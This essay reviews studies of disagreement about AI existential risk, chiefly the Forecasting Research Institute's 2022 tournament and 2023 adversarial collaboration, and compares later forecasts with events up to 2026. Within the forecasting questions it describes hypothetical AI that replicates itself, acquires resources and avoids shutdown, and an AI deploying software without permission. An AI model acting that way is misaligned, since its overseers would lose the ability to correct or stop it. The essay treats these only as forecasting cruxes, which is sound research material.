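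Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting it. Some 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

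The evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, and worried people may read more about safety. Safety researchers, many of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI risk, know the terms and are worried, so including them could produce part of the correlation. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. About half the sample expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence".

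Field tested the effect of reading by randomly giving respondents one of four short texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, about the difficulty of giving machines the right goals; a vivid account of rapid progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; or, as a control, a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the type of text made little difference. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a good introduction to reduce it, although five minutes of reading is a weak test of that. The sample was also small. About one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and only 87 continued past the reading.

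## Studies that set sceptics and worried experts to persuade each other

Surveys collect people's estimates without requiring them to respond to opposing arguments. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies that gave people who disagreed about AI weeks or months to persuade each other. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started.

### The 2022 tournament

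Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works poorly for existential risk, because forecasters wait a very long time to learn how accurate they were, and earlier events that indicate the final outcome are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, therefore also rewarded participants for explaining their forecasts and persuading others.

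The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about the other dangers, but the difference was largest for AI.

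*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that neither side materially changed the other's beliefs in four months of discussion, despite the rewards.

In theory, the participants should have changed their estimates. Anyone who thinks another person's judgment is as good as their own should treat that person's estimate as evidence. Participants who barely changed their estimates must have given the other side's judgment little weight, or had already allowed for it. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who share a prior, reason by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates cannot go on disagreeing. His theorem doesn't strictly apply here because the participants did not share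 a prior.

The blogger Scott Alexander suspected, more simply, that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had forgotten some smart people thought recent AI advances were mostly hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw his team's comments and messages decline over the months. If these critics were right, the tournament did not show whether the arguments would persuade people who engaged with them.

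### The 2023 collaboration

The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views design or carry out together to find out why they disagree. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* credits Daniel Kahneman with pioneering the method, out of frustration with scholars who talked past each other. The adversaries first identify exactly where they disagree, then agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Together they gather that evidence and publish the result, whichever side it favours. Nobody can yet gather the decisive evidence in a dispute about the year 2100, so this project concentrated on the first two steps.

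For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the 2022 tournament. They had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and had published much of the case for worry.

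A superforecaster whom the tournament had persuaded to give an estimate above 1% could not have joined the sceptics. The sceptics had therefore already heard some of the arguments and resisted them, so the result is weak evidence of how a newcomer would respond.

Participants could earn an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. They argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. In these calls, each tried to summarise the other's view. Moderators sat in on about 35 of the calls and stepped in a few times when forum threads turned combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who argues that this may be the most important century in history. Most of the sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

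The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below a million, for at least a million years.

| Probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
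|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% when measured by the logarithm of the odds, which gives more weight to changes near zero. The sceptics did not clearly move, since their median rose while their mean fell. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who had only corrected a typing error.

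In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six said that after GPT-4 came out, politicians and the public took the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of these three cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more feasible. A fourth person had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most a few people changed their estimates because of the debate.

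The two groups also disagreed when the question covered disasters that left many survivors. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the worried experts' was 32%.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues set out four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first, Alexander's, was that the two sides had spent too little time on each other's arguments or had misunderstood them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Afterwards, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that concerned participants pointed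 to fast progress, the difficulty of controlling AI systems, and companies' incentives to be careless.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation, which seems about right, since someone can recite an argument without ever having taken it seriously. Three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned position, they left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right. That argument makes catastrophe the default, so the sceptics missed the point that the burden of proof depends on.

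The sceptics had extra reading and expert sessions to acquaint them with the case for worry, but the concerned group had no equivalent introduction to the case for scepticism. This imbalance matters for Alexander's objection. The project was a reasonable test of whether more exposure to the arguments would alarm these sceptics, and they did not become alarmed. It was a weaker test of whether 80 hours with the sceptics' best material would calm the concerned group.

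Sceptics were also much more likely than concerned participants to name precaution as one of the best arguments for worry. Many found even their own low estimates worrying. One sceptic accepted much of the worried group's conclusion about policy despite rejecting its probability. Comparing a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity with a 25% chance, this sceptic said that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

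### How much an answer could change a mind

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to find a crux, a question whose answer would change their view of the larger dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and developed four that took about an hour each. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030.

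To compare cruxes, the organisers used two measures. The *value of information* of a crux is how much a person expects the answer to change their own probability of catastrophe. Someone who now gives catastrophe a probability p, and would give it q after learning the answer, has moved a distance D:

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of the distances for the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

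value of information = P(yes) × D(if yes) + P(no) × D(if no)

Suppose a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance. They think a crux has a 20% chance of coming true, and their estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% plus 0.8 × 29.7% comes to 25%. With natural logarithms, the distances are 0.123 if the crux comes true and 0.0057 if it doesn't, and their weighted average is 0.029. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.562 on the same measure. The crux is therefore about 5% as informative as the oracle, even though its coming true would cut the participant's estimate by three-quarters.

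The best crux was at least that good for at least half of the concerned group. For at least half of the sceptics, the best crux was worth at least 9.5% as much as an oracle, though an oracle would only confirm what most sceptics already believed.

A crux has no value to a person if neither answer would change their forecast. In an example that the Forecasting Research Institute published with its data, a participant gives AI doom a 3% chance and would still say 3% after a cyberattack that killed or injured a hundred people. Six of the 33 questions had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require testing before release, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles by itself. People often cite growth figures or new capabilities when they argue about AI's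 risks, but these participants said in advance that such news would not change their forecasts.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if, in 2030, the typical superforecaster put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. Concerned participants would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if three of five named safety researchers said they had halved their estimates. The same change by those researchers would not move the median sceptic's estimate at all. "They seem to think very differently to me," one sceptic explained, so if the researchers could not convince them now, it was unclear why a later change should.

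This could be simple conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence. Either way, each group had in effect chosen its own judges, and neither accepted the other's.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much the answer to a crux would reduce the disagreement between two people, on average. Rosenberg and colleagues consider how much each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's probability if the other turned out to be right. Adding the two gains for people who give probabilities a and b produces:

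disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

A question's value of discrimination is how much the sceptics and worried experts disagree now minus how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. It is negative if the answer is likely to increase their disagreement.

In an ideal crux, people would differ only about whether something will happen. Suppose Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but they agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Almost all of their disagreement will then be gone by 2030, whether or not the growth happens.

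The project found nothing like this. Its best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

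| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 22%. The expected gap after 2030 is 0.22 × 30.3 plus 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale, the crux removes 5.35% of their disagreement.

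If an evaluator found these abilities, both of them would become more worried, but Yael's worry would grow much more, so the gap between them would widen. They can expect to end up closer mainly because the evaluator will more likely find nothing, which would make Yael a little less worried.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later exceed 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than their current one. Someone who expects their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. The organisers add that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less to begin with.

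A single finding could still matter a lot if others followed. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance of happening and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it did, so two or three independent findings of that strength would bring a sceptic to about the concerned group's starting forecast. However, the project did not ask participants what they would think if several cruxes came true together.

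The two sides might also interpret the same result differently. One sceptic, given the alias James, said that a model could meet the criteria "but only barely", and that a positive finding would probably make people work harder on safety. In the concerned group, some thought a positive finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would be good news that evaluators had caught the problem. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post found the detailed criteria confusing, and thought one of them was much harder than the rest for large models built for specialised hardware to meet. Unless the two sides agree on the wording in advance, people who disagree about AI in 2030 may also disagree about whether the crux came true.

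The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. But participants did not agree on which side such growth would support. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought the opposite, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others reasoned that an economy could only grow that fast if people had AI under control.

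All of these figures depend on people predicting what they would believe in circumstances they can barely imagine, and their answers seem unstable. In a ten-minute exercise, the median concerned participant said that two separate, escalating incidents in which AI killed large numbers of people would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the median was 17%, which would mean that the same events lowered their estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because of new attention from policymakers. Each group had 11 people, so many of the rankings among cruxes could be due to chance, though the METR question stood out under either wording. It was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

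### What has happened since 2023

The METR question was still open in December 2026. It narrows the gap mainly if the event does not happen, which cannot be confirmed before the deadline. The questions about superforecasters' opinions cannot be settled early either, because they are about what those forecasters will think in 2030.

Evidence relevant to some other candidates has already appeared. Sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. An AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 is at least close to the kind of result the question was meant to cover. But the median sceptic had said such a success would not change their estimate, and the median concerned participant had expected to become very slightly less worried. By their own account, then, one of the most striking advances since 2023 should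 have done almost nothing to settle the dispute.

METR's 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic bears on two cruxes that both groups regarded as alarming. One was a hundredfold fall, within one month, in the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in a major field. The other was an AI that, without being asked, writes software that is better at writing AI than it is, and deploys that software without permission. A doubling in the pace of improvement, with AI helping human researchers, is well short of both events, but it makes them somewhat more plausible than they were in 2023, when the median sceptic gave each a 2% chance.

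The sceptics said they would halve their risk estimates, from 0.1% to 0.05%, if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030. Investment in generative AI rose sharply instead. But the sceptics had given such a fall only a 5% chance, so its absence should barely change their estimates.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups disagreed about the long run, though they agreed surprisingly closely on how likely powerful AI was by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

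At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen and the median concerned participant gave 40%, so the two groups disagreed mainly about timing.

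| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates for this wider set of outcomes before 2100 differed by a factor of less than five, whereas their final estimates for existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from asking about the most extreme outcome by a fairly early date. The groups differed most over AI causing extinction without human misuse. Concerned participants gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction in this way by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.02%.

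Participants also named the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future and gained as much power over them as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, though three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

Sceptics who expect AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century still think it will take another three and a half centuries to become dominant, and the reason is not obvious. In written reasons and follow-up calls, they argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues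 regard the explanation as preliminary. Sceptics who rely on it need to show why each of these obstacles would last for centuries.

The agreement on 30% and 40% also deserves some caution. Nobody has a track record on thousand-year questions. The format of a question can greatly change estimates of rare events, and the organisers did not test whether theirs affected the answers, so the two groups could have given similar round numbers without sharing any view of the future. The agreement is more useful as evidence that neither group thinks the danger is a fantasy, since even the lower estimate gives AI a 30% chance of causing one of these disasters.

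### Which claim needs the extraordinary evidence

The fourth explanation was that the groups differed about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought the claim that AI would kill everyone within decades needed special support, because humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it extraordinary that people would keep surviving beside something smarter than themselves, since the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

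Each group thus used the same rule to place the burden of proof on the other. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success", in which people survive unless a series of things goes wrong, and the concerned group's reasoning "default-failure", in which people die unless a series of things goes right. These correspond to the earlier lists of steps and safeguards.

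The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics thought that the world is complicated, that it usually changes slowly, and that long theoretical arguments about the future tend to be wrong. Worried participants thought base rates were a poor guide to something this new and were more willing to follow an argument through several steps. As a result, the groups often didn't address each other's points. When worried participants asked for a refutation of a specific argument, sceptics tended to reply that the distant future is hard to predict. Worried participants, in turn, didn't always have an answer when sceptics asked exactly how the threat would materialise.

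One reader on the EA Forum suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it was predicting something without precedent. AGI has never existed, no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and no supply chain has ever run without people. A sceptic can point to this record, while anyone who predicts a departure from it has to explain why the future will be different, "so the burden of proof is on you". On this view, the sceptics might argue just as theoretically if precedent were against them.

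That may explain the style of argument, but the precedents support these particular sceptics less than they seem to. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, so they already expected part of the historical pattern to end. Once that happens, the years without such AI will be weak evidence of what it does next. The precedents that remain relevant are those about people's ability to keep dangerous things under control, and the concerned group has its own precedents on that question.

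Another reader replied that a hard position to argue for is usually a false one. This reader thought the failure to persuade people chosen for their predictive record was an "extremely strong signal" that the case for alarm was not good enough, and would have felt quite different if the superforecasters had gone up to even 1% or 2%. Their record, however, comes mostly from geopolitical questions that closed within two years. The failure to persuade them is also strong evidence only if a sound argument would have changed their minds. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, so they might well have kept their estimates even if this one had been correct, in which case the failure is weak evidence against it. By the same reasoning, the concerned group's refusal to come down to 1% is weak evidence against the sceptics.

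A third reader asked whether the concerned group trusts multi-step theories on all subjects or only on this one. If its members trust them only here, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Nobody has checked, though the institute lists this among the questions it would like to study.

### Whether the method works better elsewhere

Failure to converge is less telling because adversarial collaborations do not usually change minds. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted the participants in 18 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 scholars from 13 of them replied. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said that the results favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents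 had not changed their minds enough.

These people had designed experiments with their opponents and seen the data, but none reported a defeat. Some may have been reasoning in their own favour. Or, as one of the neutral arbiters suggested, both sides may have been exaggerating, and the results may have shown each to be partly right. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because no scholar from an abandoned project replied and the answers were self-reported. Tetlock, who co-authored both the tournament and the 2023 project, also has a stake in the method.

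In one of the projects on their list, Bowes and colleagues (2023) brought together psychologists who disagreed over whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are slower than others to revise their beliefs when they see evidence. They found small and inconsistent effects, and put the conclusion in their title, "The Answer Depends on the Question". The results did not clearly favour any of the rival theories, but they made it harder to claim that one political camp is much more rigid than the other.

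Consciousness research offers a similar case. In a large collaboration that tested integrated information theory against a leading rival, the theory did not win but its competitor did worse, according to *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* points out that because every theory must make a prediction about a shared test, the adversaries may settle for a test that none of them considers central. The METR crux has some of this weakness. Both groups accepted it as relevant, but it did not address many sceptics' main doubt, which was whether an AI with those abilities would want to kill everyone and could do so.

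Part of the problem may be that eight weeks was too short. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* argues that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a decade-long debate, and that a long, well-funded programme is needed. The institute has asked whether smaller teams that met in person and worked for longer would do better. Language models might reduce the work involved. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, examined whether the models could organise the information, structure the debate and suggest experiments.

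The two sides of the AI dispute could also set a standard of proof before the results come in. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, scholars who expected students to discriminate against conservative views worked with critics who expected better motives, under an impartial referee. The first group declared in advance that 20% support for restrictions would count as a problem. They admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could change it after seeing the data.

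The participants in the 2023 project did something similar by recording what they would believe after each outcome. Isch and colleagues recommend such records because they make it harder for people to hold on to a position that has failed. If no evaluator has found the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the organisers can ask Yael whether Yael's probability has fallen from 22.9% to 19.4%, as Yael predicted.

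## Forecasts checked against events since 2022

Nobody can check Yael's forecast until 2030, but other forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines, and events have settled several more before theirs. These forecasts give some idea of which defaults have worked for AI so far and how much people change their views when one fails.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. They included three on AI benchmarks and one on when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

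| What AI achieved by 2025 | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters who give many events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 to happen, so the olympiad result alone proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain by bad luck. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters', the likelihood ratios for the four outcomes are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplied together, they give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But the outcomes were not independent, because a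 general improvement in language models would make all four more likely. If they amounted to one event, the ratio would be only between 2 and 4.

The experts' advantage in forecasting AI did not extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. The results therefore don't support a general rule that technology moves faster than people expect.

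Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

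### Why simple rules were hard to beat

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and has been growing by 1% a year. Two years ahead, the "no change" rule predicts 100 and the rule that continues the trend predicts about 102, and both will probably be close. A person who has read about a promising new project may predict 110 and do worse than either rule. For an event such as the use of a nuclear weapon, "no change" means that it won't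 happen, which is right in most years.

An average over many such questions can hide a bad failure on a few. In a hypothetical set of 40 questions, 36 are about slow-moving things and four are about AI. Forecasting "no change" gives an average error of 0.05 on the slow questions and 0.90 on the AI questions, while a human forecaster's average errors are 0.10 and 0.70. Over all 40 questions, "no change" has the lower average error, 0.135 compared with 0.16, although it was clearly worse on the AI questions.

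"No change" has been a poor default forecast for AI since 2022, because it would have missed the rise in benchmark scores and the gold medal. Extending trends has worked much better, though it has sometimes underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own projections, which he published in March 2025 by extending existing trends to the end of 2026, also underestimated progress.

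This changes what each side has to explain about the next year or two, though it is weak evidence about 2050. Someone who expects AI to stop improving now needs a specific reason, such as a shortage of chips or money, because that assumption has failed repeatedly. A forecast that progress will speed up also needs a reason, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is one.

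### Accuracy and views on extinction

The organisers had hoped to learn whose views about extinction deserved more trust. They sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Neither sceptics nor worried participants can therefore cite their accuracy in the tournament as support for their estimates of risk. Some people had treated the fact that superforecasters remained unalarmed as strong evidence because of their forecasting record, but in this tournament better short-term records were not associated with lower estimates of risk.

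Finding no correlation is also only weak evidence that none exists. With 38 questions and forecasters of similar skill, much of the ranking is due to luck, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else. Most of the questions were not about AI, and none of the four in the table tested whether people could control AI.

The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

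### How one panel moved in nine months

Researchers can score forecasts to see who was wrong, but they have to ask the same people again to find out whether events changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one case from April and May 2026. Members of LEAP, a panel that answers monthly questions about AI, repeated a forecast they had first made in the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040.

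The panel used a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. It places credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panellist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the organisers used these to calculate an expected level.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
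|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Neither group had assigned opponents or calls with moderators, yet in relative terms they converged much more than the participants in the 2023 collaboration. However, the subject was less divisive, since people who agree that AI will matter as much as electricity can still disagree completely about whether it will kill everyone.

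About 74% of panellists stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The last group lowered their forecasts despite AI's rapid progress in those nine months. Some may have decided that its social effects were lagging, but people also answer a difficult question somewhat differently when they repeat it without looking at their old answer. If most of the large changes were noise of this kind, the small rise in the average is a better guide to the effect of events than the number of people who changed their forecasts.

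The wording again affects how large the shift sounds. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, which sounds like a much bigger shift than a fifth of a level. But someone's most likely level can change when their forecast has barely moved, for example from 35% on level 8 and 36% on level 9 to 36% on level 8 and 35% on level 9.

The panellists also forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Because of that assumption, the experts' date is earlier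 than the year by which they would give AGI an even chance. An even chance overall corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5%, and the experts' conditional probability was 75% by 2065, so that year is probably in the late 2050s.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The comparison shows that the panel's average rose, but not why, because there was no randomly chosen control group kept from hearing about AI during the nine months. New models may have impressed the panelists. Some panelists may also have read the panel's earlier results and moved their forecasts towards the group's. That could explain why the superforecasters' average got closer to the experts', but not why the experts' average, which was already higher, also rose. The people who answered both surveys may also differ from those who dropped out.

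The second survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and METR published a striking result for a new Anthropic model on 8 May. This created a small natural experiment, since one could compare the panellists who answered before that date with those who answered after it. But people who answer in the last three days of a survey may be busier or less interested than the rest, so random assignment would be better. The organisers could randomly split the panel in half and survey one half shortly before an expected release and the other shortly after. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the release or from something else that happened that week.

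The large surveys of AI researchers show a similar shift and have the same difficulty. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by about 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation for the 13-year drop, but the two surveys also had different respondents.

Later LEAP waves have mostly covered new subjects. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progressed slowly to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. These experts therefore thought capability affected risk, whereas the participants in 2023 had said that several kinds of new ability would leave their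 estimates unchanged. But the effect is moderate. Someone who considered only those two scenarios and raised the chance of the rapid one from 25% to 50% would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 4% to 6%.

### Forecasts that events overtook

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematics problems. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

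OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude on the proof, which was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

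A 60% forecast for 2040 is not wrong because the event came early, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. The reasons behind the low forecasts are more revealing. Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities argued from a base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At a steady rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one more within t years is:

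chance of a solution within t years = 1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from the survey, the old rate gives about a 9% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. These are the chances that anyone would solve a problem, with or without AI, and the median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost exactly matched them. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored the base rate or said AI had made it irrelevant. They turned out to have the better argument, because the old rate described what people could do by themselves.

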